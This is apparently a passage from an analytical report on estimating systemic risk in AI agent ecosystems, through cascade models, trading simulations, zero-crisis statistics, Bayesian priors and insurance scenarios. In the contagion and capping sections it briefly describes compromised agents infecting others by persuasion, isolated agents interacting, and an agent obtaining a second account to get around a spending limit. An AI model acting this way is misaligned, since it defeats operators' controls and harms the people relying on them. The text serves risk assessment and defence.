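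*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every input when they act alone and still form an unsafe system. For instance, if one agent can delete only a company's files and another only the backups, neither can destroy the data alone, but together they can. Even perfect tests of each agent in isolation therefore cannot certify an ecosystem as safe. The proof does not establish how common such combinations are, but a researcher could still measure how the agents behave together.

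### Measuring agents in context

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested whether measurements of single agents predict cascades. Each agent saw a political post and how many of the accounts it followed had shared it, then decided whether to share it too. For each combination of post, number of accounts followed and number of sharers, Baumann and Starnini queried the language model 200 times and recorded how often it chose to share. They used these frequencies to predict how far each post would spread and compared the predictions with simulations in which 1,000 language-model agents made every decision.

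The calculation worked only if it included the number of accounts each agent followed. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When the same fraction of 100 contacts had shared it, the agent did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Which post it was mattered most when few contacts had shared it. When one of three contacts had, the agents shared a post about gun rights 82% of the time and each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time.

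With the full set of measurements, the calculation closely matched the simulated cascades, including the point at which a small increase in initial sharers made a post spread through most of the network. When Baumann and Starnini instead averaged the responses of agents with different numbers of contacts, the calculation predicted that three of the posts would spread more easily than they did. For the post about gun rights, on a network with few links, it missed a jump in the simulated cascade from 1.6% of agents to 73%. The direction of the error could not have been predicted from the network alone.

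This is good evidence that researchers can calculate a tipping point by measuring single agents, without having seen a cascade. But the test was unusually favourable to the argument. All agents ran on one model, had no memory, and affected one another through a single known channel. The simulation also gave them the same kind of prompt as the measurements. Baumann and Starnini say that agreement is expected in these conditions, so the test mainly shows which measurements a modeller needs. A real agent may also respond to its earlier conversations, its instructions and the incentives it faces, and the measurements would have to include each of these.

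Experiments with trading agents show that measurements from ordinary conditions can be badly misleading. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) placed language-model traders in a simulated market where the true value of an asset was known. When the agents read mixed market commentary, every order pushed the price towards that value. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments claiming that the reported value was 25–30% too high. The share of orders in the right direction fell to between 42% and 68%, depending on the model. In a market made up entirely of these agents, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. A modeller who had calibrated on ordinary news would have concluded that more agents make the market more accurate, but under misinformation they made it less accurate.

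### Missing channels, changing models and larger populations

A modeller may measure one channel correctly and still get the wrong answer because another is missing. Nagaraj and Lee give an example in which compromised agents infect others through shared software with a branching ratio of 0.8, which is too low to sustain an outbreak. If compromised agents can also persuade others through messages, adding 0.4, the combined ratio R becomes 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet. Adding the ratios assumes that an agent infected through either channel can spread the problem through both. Without that assumption, the larger ratio would determine whether an outbreak could sustain itself, and the fleet would remain below the threshold.

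OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which agents meant to be isolated interacted at scale. This is evidence that channels can appear that no model included. Russo therefore advises treating a connection missing from the records as unknown rather than absent.

Nagaraj and Lee propose a check for missing channels. A supervisor would estimate a fleet's risk twice, once from its individual agents and once from indicators such as how many agents share a model and how long ago someone last reviewed it. In their simulation, the indicators explained 95% of the variation in the agent-based estimate when they covered every channel, and 53% when they missed one. A large gap between the two estimates is therefore a sign that a channel may be missing, but a small gap doesn't rule this out, because both estimates could omit the same channel.

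Measurements also become outdated when developers replace their models. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that corrected a mispriced asset. The rest of the response was more strongly correlated between more capable models. Capability and having the same provider together accounted for about half of the variation in correlation between pairs of models. The 21 pairs came from seven models, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent observations would be. If the pattern holds, each new generation of models will make agents more alike, and a correlation measured this year will underestimate next year's.

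The remaining premise concerns scale. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) used single agents' responses to derive equations for very large populations in which agents settle on one of two words. For most combinations of model and word pair, either only one word was a stable outcome or both were. When both are stable, the result depends on the starting point, so knowing how every agent responds is not enough to predict it.

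*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) replaces language-model agents with simple stand-ins fitted to their decisions, so that large societies can be simulated with little compute. It warns that a model can get the average right but miss the tail, that exponents from small populations can agree by accident, and that a cause affecting all agents can produce a power law even in a system without a tipping point. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) feeds the decisions of real language models into a simulated market to find how many agents it takes for correlated trades to cause a crash. That number depends on how the simulated market turns trades into prices, which can't be learned by testing the agents.

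### A model of AI wealth advisers

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, estimated losses for a whole system from the behavior of its parts. The model simulates AI agents that manage people's savings in a market of 20 stocks. Each agent forms a view of the stocks, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades at once. Clients talk to their agents more often after large price moves, which leads to more trading. The simulated agents follow fixed rules and are not language models.

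The danger comes from the automatic risk checks. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve their holdings once a client has lost 15%. These sales push prices down and make them more volatile, so other agents sell too.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stock returns | 20 large American companies, 1990–2022 (33 years) | Market data |
| Largest model provider's share | 80.5% among consumers, 40% among businesses | Data on usage and spending |
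| Correlation between models' views | 0.48, or 0.78 as a stress case | Measured on language models; 0.48 comes from Ross and colleagues |
| Effect of sales on prices | Proportional to the square root of orders not yet absorbed | Studies of trading |
| Part of each view specific to the client | 40% | Assumption |
| Agents with each risk rule | 50% and 30% | Assumption; the rules resemble those of existing funds |
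| Share of the stock market that agents manage | 5%, varied from 1% to 15% | Assumption |

Agents' share of the market is the most important assumption, because large-scale data on their trading do not yet exist. Kohli bases the range for this share on a survey of investors and the size of existing digital advisers and funds, and treats the share as a scenario variable, not an estimate.

The measured inputs determine how varied the agents' views are. Kohli combines the correlation between models, ρ, with the concentration of providers, H, which is the sum of their squared market shares. For consumers H is 0.66, so

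ρ + (1 − ρ)H = 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66 = 0.82.

Multiplying by the 60% of each view that is not specific to the client gives 0.49. The number of independent decision-makers is the inverse of this, about 2.0, however many million clients there are. With the stress value of 0.78 for ρ, it would be 1.8, so the rising correlation between models would make little difference to this particular result.

Kohli's main measure of risk is how far the agents' own trading pushes down the stock index over five days. It reports the fall that is exceeded in only 1% of five-day periods. This fall is 62 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) if agents manage 1% of the market, 141 if they manage 5%, and 216 if they manage 15%. It does not increase when all agents use the same model, because differences of opinion mostly move money from one stock to another. Agents sell the whole market at once because of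 their risk rules.

Dividing clients among ten equal providers had no detectable effect on market-wide selling. The combination of spreading trades over five days, varying the thresholds in the risk rules and capping agents' daily trading reduced it by 63%. Kohli says these results qualify Nagaraj and Lee's call to reduce dependence on shared models. Dividing clients among providers still helped when one provider's model misread the news. Such an error lowered the index by up to 105 basis points if the provider served 80% of agents, but by only 19 if it was one of ten equal providers.

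These conclusions rely on the square-root rule for prices, under which four times as much selling only doubles the fall. Kohli also tried a version in which the fall was proportional to the sales and every agent had a risk rule. Raising the agents' share from 5% to 20% then increased the tail measure from 308 to 1,052 basis points. In theory, proportional price effects can produce a critical share, at which each round of selling causes another just as large. Whether a market has a critical share therefore depends on how prices respond to sales, and evidence from ordinary trading may not show how they would respond in a crash.

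To compare the model with known crises, Kohli replayed the share prices of past crashes and added the agents' trades. In the replay, agents managing 10% of the market deepened the 2020 crash by 858 basis points, from 39.7% to about 48%. Agents managing 5% deepened it by 610 basis points. In the 2008 crash, a 10% share made the lowest point 148 basis points shallower, because agents sold early and bought again before the market reached it.

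The 95% interval around the 858 is ±112, but it covers only random variation between simulation runs, not uncertainty about the agents' share or their rules. The replay also adds the agents' sales to prices that already reflect sales by funds with similar rules. If agents took over some of those funds' business instead of adding to it, the extra decline would probably be smaller.

### A test on economies from the same model

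Kohli also proposes a fragility index that supervisors could calculate without seeing any client's portfolio. The index combines how much agents' total trading varies from day to day, how volatile the market is, and how strongly trades move prices, then divides the result by 1 − κ, where κ is the fraction of a price fall that the agents' reaction adds in the next round. This division produces the same kind of amplification as 1/(1 − R) in a branching process.

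Kohli tested the index on 240 simulated economies with randomly chosen parameters, each lasting five years, using the index from the first half of each economy to forecast the tail measure in the second half. Kohli fitted the relationship on 160 economies and checked it on the other 80, where the index explained 56% of the variation in the logarithm of the tail measure (R² = 0.56). The agents' share of the market explained 23%, and the concentration of providers explained none. The average forecast error was 39 basis points, compared with a median tail measure of 87.

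All 240 economies came from the same model. They differed in their parameters, including the number of providers and how quickly agents traded, but shared the same kinds of agent, risk rules and square-root response of prices. The 80 test economies weren't used to fit the line, but they were built on the same theory as the line itself. The result shows that the index is consistent with Kohli's model and works better there than the obvious alternatives. It can't show that the index agrees with real markets, where agents might also copy one another's messages or other investors might buy what the agents sell. Kohli accepts that the link between the index and losses should be re-estimated once there are data on agents' actual trades.

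The test also provides little information about cascades. Leaving κ out of the index gave the same R² of 0.56, because feedback was weak in almost all the simulated economies. The test therefore doesn't show whether the index can identify an economy close to a tipping point. The agents' trading also causes falls larger than the tail measure two or three times in an average year, so an index that forecasts this measure may not forecast a crisis. Danielsson saw the same weakness in common measures of market risk.

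A more demanding test would need the total trades of real agents, which platforms could report without revealing individual clients. Supervisors could calculate the index each year and compare it with the market falls that followed. A few years would be enough to test its forecasts of bad weeks, but not its forecasts of crises.

### The least estimable parameters

Nagaraj and Lee are more pessimistic about calibration. In their models, the risk of system-wide failure depends mainly on how often a common shock strikes, how strongly each agent is exposed to it, and how easily failure passes between agents. These parameters are the hardest to estimate because a fleet of agents may have had zero or one system-wide events in its history. Attackers make this worse because they look for weaknesses that the existing estimates do not cover.

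Testing agents more thoroughly would not show how often common shocks will occur. An experiment can measure how many agents a faulty update would disable, but the chance that a provider releases one next year depends on how the provider develops and checks its models. Similarly, Kohli's model can calculate what happens after a provider's model misreads the news, but the size and timing of that error are inputs.

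Nagaraj and Lee also conclude that data on total failures cannot separate a hidden common cause from contagion without strong assumptions, a difficulty economists also met with corporate defaults. They add a third possibility, that agents adjust their behaviour to the average behaviour of their peers. All three produce failures that cluster in time, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them.

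Experiments could help distinguish failures that spread between agents from failures with a common cause. Nagaraj and Lee suggest varying which agents may contact which others, for reasons unrelated to their risk of failure. If agents with more contacts fail more often, failure is probably passing between them, whereas a common cause is more likely if the number of contacts makes no difference. Nagaraj and Lee's pessimism is therefore better justified about how often common shocks occur than about how failures spread, at least through channels that someone has thought to test.

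For the parameters that remain unknown, Nagaraj and Lee recommend asking experts for values or assuming stressful ones, and then varying them to see how much the results change. Kohli does much the same with the agents' share of the market, and raising it from 1% to 15% increases the tail measure by a factor of 3.5.

The range can be far wider in a system near a threshold. In Nagaraj and Lee's example with two channels, the contribution of persuasion to R is unknown. If it is 0.2, R is exactly 1 and the outbreak stays contained, but if it is 0.8, the outbreak can reach 64% of the fleet. An insurer could not set a price from that range, but a fleet operator could still use it to decide that agents should not be free to message one another until someone has measured how easily they are persuaded.

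## What an absence of crises can prove

AI agent ecosystems have had no systemic crisis so far, so any estimate of how often crises occur has to start from a count of zero. That count can still rule out high rates. Two years without a crisis would be almost impossible if crises struck every month, but could easily happen if they struck once every ten years, which would already be a serious risk.

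### The limit from zero events

Suppose crises arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT = −ln 0.05, or about 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/T. After two years without a crisis, the bound is 1.5 crises a year. Lowering it to one crisis in 100 years would take 300 years without a crisis.

The bound means that any rate above 1.5 crises a year would have given two quiet years a chance of less than 5%. It does not mean that the rate is probably close to 1.5. A rate of one crisis per decade would produce two quiet years 82% of the time, and one per century 98% of the time, so the record hardly helps to choose between them.

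Choosing when the record starts also takes judgement. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gives four years and a bound of 0.75 crises a year, but early chatbots rarely acted on their own, so the first years provide little evidence about agents.

### Counting agent-hours instead of years

Developers may prefer to count agent-hours, but this does not change the bound for the ecosystem as a whole. A million agents that run continuously for two years accumulate 17.5 billion agent-hours, so 3/T is 1.7 × 10^(−10) crises per agent-hour. That rate looks extremely low, but the same agents run for 8.76 billion agent-hours a year, and multiplying the two numbers gives 1.5 crises a year again.

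Counting in agent-hours does help someone who runs a small part of the ecosystem, provided that each agent-hour has its own independent chance of starting a crisis. A company with 1,000 of the agents could then conclude that they start at most 0.0015 crises a year. Road safety researchers pool vehicles in the same way. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that it would take 275 million miles of test driving to show, with 95% confidence, that self-driving cars cause no more than about one death per 100 million miles. Driving continuously at 25 miles per hour, 100 vehicles would cover that distance in 12.5 years and 1,000 vehicles in 15 months.

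Pooling fails if the agents share the cause of the crisis. Suppose only a faulty update from the provider of the agents' model can cause one. The relevant observation period is then the two years that provider has gone without releasing such an update, whether it serves a thousand agents or a million. The company with 1,000 agents is exposed to every faulty update, so its bound is 1.5 crises a year, a thousand times the pooled figure. As with countries that suffer the same banking crisis, the effective sample size is far smaller than the number of agents.

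Some researchers who test agents already allow for this. *AgentS4D* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents that work with files and tools, derives many test cases from each of 76 tasks. Because cases derived from the same task are not independent, it calculates its margins of error by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures could, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

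Pooling also requires constant conditions, but the number of agents is growing. If it doubles every six months and the risk is proportional to it, two years of records contain only as many agent-hours as eight months at the present size. The bound is 4.4 crises a year at the present size and 9.6 for the coming year if growth continues. If agents also become more closely connected as they multiply, the branching ratio R may rise, making records from the early years even less useful for predicting future crises.

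### Why testing cannot establish ultra-low failure rates

Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and test budgets for such systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

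Repairing faults as they appear speeds this up far too little. Butler and Finelli extrapolated how the failure rates of six test programs would fall as programmers removed one fault after another. They estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that frequent faults appear first, so each repair tends to remove less risk than the one before and take longer to reach. They cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time. Such a fault would appear about 200 times a year among a million independent copies, but a flaw that appears only when a whole ecosystem is in an unusual state has just one copy in which to appear.

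Engineers also hoped to build reliable systems from several unreliable programs. Separate teams write three versions of the same program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. But suppose some inputs are hard for all the teams, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would then have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the engineers would believe the system was about 300 times safer than it is. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than independence would predict.

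Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and can process test inputs quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to about 16 months. Developers could test an emergency shutdown command for agents this way. They could also simulate an entire ecosystem faster than real time, though, as with any simulation, it may not resemble the real one.

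Littlewood and Strigini calculated what a quiet record implies for the future. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, the chance that a system with t₀ quiet years will stay quiet for another t years is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

The chance that the next quiet period will be at least as long as the last is therefore exactly 50%. After two quiet years, the chance of ten more is 17%. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

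### How the prior decides the answer

Littlewood and Strigini's formula comes from Bayesian inference, which combines a prior (a probability distribution for what someone believed before seeing the data) with the data. For an event rate, a convenient prior is the gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. We can think of them as a imaginary events in b imaginary years. After x real events in t real years, the average of the updated distribution is

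(a + x)/(b + t).

With no events, x is zero and the estimate is a/(b + t). The table compares four priors. The flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, produces the 50% result. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for analysts who want to add little information of their own, corresponds to half an event in zero time.

| Prior | a | b | Mean rate per year after 2 quiet years | After 20 quiet years | Chance of a crisis in the third year, if the first two were quiet |
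|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 33% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 18% |
| One event in 10 years | 1 | 10 | 0.083 | 0.033 | 8% |
| One event in 100 years | 1 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 1% |

After two quiet years, the highest estimate is about 50 times the lowest, although all four use the same data. The estimate in the last row has barely changed, because two years add only 2% to the 100 imaginary years it started with. With the Jeffreys prior, it would take 50 quiet years for the mean to fall to one crisis per century.

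The flat and Jeffreys priors both give a lot of weight to very high rates, which few people would have found plausible beforehand, so they are not neutral in any useful sense. Littlewood and Strigini call their own flat prior rather unrealistic. But an optimistic prior doesn't make the record more informative. In one of their examples, an observer wants to conclude from 1,000 failure-free hours that a system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. With a typical prior that leads to this conclusion, the observer must have believed the chance was 46% before seeing the record.

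### The least favourable prior

Few experts can state a complete prior, and an insurer or regulator might not trust one made up for convenience. With conservative Bayesian inference, the expert states only one or two beliefs, and the analysis uses the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the most pessimistic result.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, applied this to the probability that a safety system fails when it has to act. Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that this probability is at most y. The least favourable prior puts all of that confidence exactly at y and the remaining doubt at certain failure. The probability of failure is then

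y(1 − x) + x.

If we are 99% confident that a system's probability of failure is at most 0.0005, the worst-case probability that it fails on its next use is 0.0105, about 20 times the limit. Nearly all of this comes from the remaining 1%, which the least favourable prior assigns to a system that always fails. A single success rules out such a system, so evidence lowers the figure quickly. After 50 successes, the least favourable prior must assign the 1% to a much lower probability of failure, and the worst case drops to 0.00057.

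The same calculation works for crises if each year counts as one trial. Suppose an expert is 90% confident that the probability of a crisis is at most 1% a year. The worst-case probability is 10.9% before any data, 2.6% after two quiet years and 1.2% after 20. If the expert is only 50% confident, the worst-case probability is still 11.5% after two quiet years. The result depends heavily on the expert's confidence, but the assessor can see where that number enters the calculation and needs to defend only that number.

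In this example, the worst-case probability can never fall below 1%, however long the quiet lasts, because the expert hasn't said how likely lower values are. Bishop and colleagues show that it can fall further if the expert gives some probability to the system having no faults. That may be reasonable for a simple program that engineers have checked mathematically, but it would be hard to defend for an open ecosystem of agents.

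Caution of this kind can raise the amount of evidence needed about tenfold. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculated how many successes it takes to justify 99% confidence that a program will handle its next 46 tasks correctly. With a flat prior, it takes 4,602. They then kept only the flat prior's probabilities for three ranges of the failure rate and let the distribution within each range be as unfavourable as possible, which raised the number to 46,861. They also stress that the least favourable prior for one question may not be the least favourable for another. An assessor who wants the chance of surviving ten years therefore has to repeat the calculation instead of reusing the result for one year.

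The method is also conservative only if the records are detailed enough. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by failing to brake. If the log records only that the monitor failed, and not how, even an assessor who tries to use the data conservatively may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A log of agent incidents that does not separate shared faults from contagion could mislead in a similar way. Salako and Muhammad also point out that a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary. Similarly, a year may have been quiet only because people intervened, as the Swiss authorities did with Credit Suisse.

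### Asking experts

One way to get a better prior is to ask people who know the system and test how well they judge uncertainty. The statistician Roger Cooke developed a widely used method for this, the classical model. Each expert first gives ranges for quantities whose true values the analyst knows but the expert does not. Suppose an expert's 90% ranges contain the true value for only four quantities out of ten. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 tries, so the analyst gives this expert little or no weight. Among the experts who pass the test, those who give narrower ranges get more weight.

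Researchers have long used Cooke's method in nuclear safety, volcanology and public health. Many experts are overconfident, which is a good reason to test them. When researchers held back some of the test questions to check the method, weighting experts by performance mostly beat a simple average, but Robert Clemen found in an early check that the advantage was small and uncertain.

This record supports using Cooke's method for quantities that resemble the test questions. An analyst could ask experts on AI agents how long the next outage at a model provider will last, and check the answers within months. But good judgement about outages may not carry over to an event with a probability of 1% a year, and experts can't be tested on past systemic crises in agent ecosystems because none are known. Bishop and colleagues consider experts very poor at estimating the extreme tails of distributions,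 and find it hard to obtain even one or two reliable points on an expert's distribution. Cooke's method is therefore more useful for estimating the inputs of a cascade model, such as how quickly operators would disconnect faulty agents, than for estimating the rate of crises.

### Borrowing rates from other systems

A prior can also come from a reference class, a group of similar systems with a longer record. Worldwide banking crises are one candidate. Reinhart and Rogoff's five crises in 131 years correspond to a gamma prior with a = 5 and b = 131. After two years without an agent crisis, the mean rate is 3.8% a year, with a 95% upper limit of 6.9%. That upper limit is too low, because the calculation treats a year of banking data as equal to a year of agent data. An analyst who thinks banking data should count for a tenth as much can divide both prior parameters by ten. The mean then falls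 slightly, to 3.3%, but the upper limit rises to 12.7%.

Like agents, banks react to one another and may all change their behaviour under stress, but banking crises usually build up over years of lending. Power grids fail within minutes, as agents might. North-eastern North America has had two systemic blackouts since 1965, which would give a rate of about 3% a year, although counting from the year of a blackout overstates it. Unlike grids, agents may find connections that nobody planned.

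Software outages are the closest analogue to a faulty model update. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. An analyst who counts this as one crisis in ten years would get a rate of 8% a year for agents. An analyst who excludes it, because most of the affected organisations recovered within days, would have no events to count and would have only the 3/T bound.

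These rates are fairly close, but analysts chose the three classes partly because they are known for their crises. Someone could instead pick technologies that have never had one. Littlewood and Strigini show that after n successes in n independent attempts, an observer with no prior knowledge should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe technologies, the chance that the next is unsafe would be one in 12, assuming it is similar to the others. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

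American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, when a flaw in the recovery software let restarting switches knock out their neighbours. The years without trouble had shown that single switches were reliable, but not that the network could withstand this kind of cascade. When neither experts nor similar systems provide a defensible crisis rate, assuming stressful values, as Nagaraj and Lee advise, is more honest than choosing a prior because it looks neutral.

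### The worst case near a reference model

Some bounds don't depend on a count of crises. One way to get such a bound is to take a reference model that may be somewhat wrong and find the worst result among all probability distributions within a chosen distance of it. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, show that for extreme events this worst result depends heavily on how one measures the distance.

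The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the usual measure of an alternative distribution's distance from the reference. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability under the alternative to its probability under the reference, averaged over outcomes drawn from the alternative. An alternative can make an extreme outcome thousands of times more likely and still count as close, because the logarithm of a large ratio is modest and the outcome remains rare. Rényi divergences, a related family with an order r above 1, use powers of the ratio and give such changes more weight. The table applies Blanchet and Murthy's formula to a distance of 0.1.

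| Probability in the reference model | Worst case, Kullback-Leibler | Worst case, Rényi of order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 0.033% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 0.001% |

With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, lowering the reference probability from one in a million to one in a billion reduces the worst-case probability by less than half, so a developer could make a system a thousand times safer and see little improvement in the bound. However small the allowed divergence, the set of distributions within it typically includes some with an infinite mean or variance, so the worst-case expected shortfall can be infinite. Blanchet and Murthy rightly call such results neither useful nor interesting.

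A Rényi divergence of order r limits how heavy the worst-case tail can be. If the reference model has a power-law tail, the worst case does too, with the tail index multiplied by (r − 1)/r. For a reference index of 3, an order of 2 gives a worst-case index of 1.5, and an order of 1.5 gives an index of 1, at which the mean becomes infinite. The allowed distance from the reference model affects how likely extreme losses are, but not the tail index. The modeller's choice of r therefore determines whether the worst-case average loss is finite.

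Blanchet and Murthy tried this on 48 years of rainfall records from south-west England. The standard method put the highest daily rainfall expected once in 100 years at 98.6 mm, give or take 17.7 mm. The worst case for an order of 2 was about 132 mm, which is a usable precaution for someone building a drain. A different standard model gave 106.3 mm, with an interval that reached 147 mm, so the worst case was above both central estimates but below the top of that interval.

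For the rainfall data, they chose the order to match the uncertainty in the fitted tail and estimated the distance from the yearly records. A modeller of agent ecosystems has no record of large cascades to use for either step, so the distance would have to come from judgement. A small distance chosen for convenience would give false reassurance. If the reference model omits a way for agents to affect one another, the true distribution may also lie outside the set. The method can still show how much a conclusion depends on the reference model. If an insurer would become insolvent under a distribution very close to that model, better estimates of R alone won't protect it.

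### Capping the loss

If a loss is capped, its maximum is known without estimating any probabilities. Suppose an insurer sells 50 policies for AI agents, each of which pays at most $20 million a year. The insurer cannot lose more than $1 billion on them in a year, even if one faulty update triggers all 50. This holds for any branching ratio, tail index or prior. However, the cap protects only the insurer, because losses above the policy limits fall on the insured companies and anyone else harmed.

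Operators can limit what agents can do. If each of 10,000 agents can spend at most $1,000 a day and the operator can stop them all within a day, the fleet can misspend at most $10 million. Dividing a fleet into isolated groups limits contagion, but it doesn't stop a common shock if every group runs the same model. Spending limits also don't cap indirect losses, for example when agents move a market with their purchases or reveal confidential data.

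An operator can also cap the number of agents while evidence accumulates. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose this for self-driving cars, with each period of safe operation supporting a larger one. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an operator with two quiet years that accepts a 5% risk of a crisis could run the same fleet for another 38 days before deciding again. The risks of successive stages add up, and the chance of a crisis before the quiet period doubles is again 50%. The benefit comes from keeping the early stages small, so that a crisis does less damage and people learn from it before they expand.

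Every cap depends on an assumption that could fail. A spending limit might have a bug, or an agent might obtain a second account. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating the probability that such an assumption holds and, to be safe, treating every violation as a failure of the whole system. This turns an untestable question about crises into one about the cap, which engineers can test thousands of times. If a spending limit blocks 3,000 forbidden payments in a row, the probability that it fails is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, provided the tests resemble what agents would attempt in a crisis.

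The licensing of the British nuclear reactor Sizewell B, which Bishop and colleagues describe, shows how a second safeguard can lower the reliability that has to be demonstrated for the first. The original plan required the software that shuts the reactor down to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review then found that once in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. The regulators accepted that figure, and extensive tests later supported it with high confidence.

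If a spending limit and an emergency stop have each passed 3,000 tests, the chance that both fail together can be capped at about one in 1,000, the same as for either one alone. Lowering that cap to one in a million would require evidence that their failures are independent. Both could run on the same cloud service, or an attacker could disable both with the same stolen password.

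## What scenarios can and cannot supply without a crisis history

A scenario might describe a large AI provider going offline for three days and its customers losing $600 million. It shows only that a loss of that size is possible, and only if the events could happen and the analyst has worked out their consequences correctly. It is not a bound on losses, and it becomes a forecast only if someone adds a probability.

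The largest loss in a set of scenarios is an upper bound only if no scenario outside the set could be worse, or if the analyst has deliberately given every assumption its worst possible value. If ten scenarios produce losses of up to $5 billion, an eleventh that nobody thought of might cost more. Nobody can list every way AI agents might affect one another, so a deliberate worst case is usually the more realistic choice.

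Adding detail makes a scenario more persuasive but less likely. An outage that starts with an expired security certificate on a holiday weekend sounds more real than "an outage", but it is only one of many ways an outage can happen. A useful probability therefore covers all events at least as bad as the scenario, however they unfold.

### When a model provider fails

Suppose businesses run a million AI agents, 40% of them on one provider's model, the share Kohli used for the largest provider among businesses. The provider goes offline for three days, and each agent that stops costs its owner $500 a day. If the failure doesn't spread, 400,000 agents stop and the loss is 400,000 × $500 × 3 = $600 million.

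Now suppose other agents depend on the work of the stopped ones, so that each stopped agent would directly stop R others on average, drawn at random from the whole million. Some of those will already have stopped, so the formula 1/(1 − R) would overstate the damage. The share z of agents that stop in the end solves

1 − z = 0.6e^(−Rz).

The 0.6 is the share of agents that use other providers, and e^(−Rz) is the chance that one of these agents escapes all the failures that could reach it.

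| Assumption about spread | Agents that stop | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400,000 | $600 million |
| R = 0.5 | 543,000 | $814 million |
| R = 1.5 | 826,000 | $1.24 billion |
| Every agent stops | 1,000,000 | $1.5 billion |

The first three rows are scenarios. The last is an upper bound, because no pattern of spread can stop more than a million agents, but it holds only for a three-day outage at $500 per agent per day. An 11-day outage would cost $2.2 billion even without any spread.

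In this example, spread can multiply the loss by at most 2.5, so the length of the outage may matter more. Most developers keep a backup with a competitor, which could shorten the interruption. But if half of the stopped agents switched, the other providers would suddenly have to serve a third more agents and might fail too. The scenario therefore shows that the other providers' spare capacity is worth measuring, but not how often a provider will fail for three days.

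### How insurers build cyber catastrophes

Insurers faced the same problem with cyber risk, which was new and had produced few catastrophes. In *Cloud Down* (2018), the London insurance market Lloyd's and the catastrophe modeling firm AIR Worldwide estimated what American businesses would lose if a cloud computing provider went completely offline.

The modelers started with a database of 12.4 million businesses that recorded, where possible, which cloud provider each one used. They then simulated an outage of a set length at one provider, calculated the online business that its customers would lose, and applied the terms of those customers' insurance policies. An outage of three to six days at one of the three largest providers would cost businesses $6.9–14.7 billion, of which insurers would pay $1.5–2.8 billion. The insured figure includes only policies that explicitly cover cyber losses.

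AIR based the lengths of the outages partly on records and partly on judgement. Of 74 recorded outages at four providers between 2009 and 2015, twelve lasted half a day or more, and the longest lasted 3.5 days. Only two affected every region of a provider's cloud, and neither lasted much longer than half a day, so a three-day outage of every region would be about six times as long as the longer of the two. AIR also included outages of up to 11 days, because it judged that an outage of more than a week was extreme but not impossible.

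A simpler method uses market shares. If a provider has 30% of the market, the insurer assumes that 30% of its customers would be affected. For one hypothetical insurer, this method gave an average loss of $1.1 billion, compared with $850 million when the analysts used data on individual customers. The method can also underestimate how many customers would be affected. Lloyd's and AIR Worldwide drew random groups of 100 companies and counted how many used Dyn, an internet service with a market share of about 4%. Only about 20% of the groups contained exactly four users, and another 20% contained six or more. Chance alone would produce this much variation. An insurer that finds its customers through one software platform could be much further from the market average, so an insurer of AI agents needs to know which models its own customers use.

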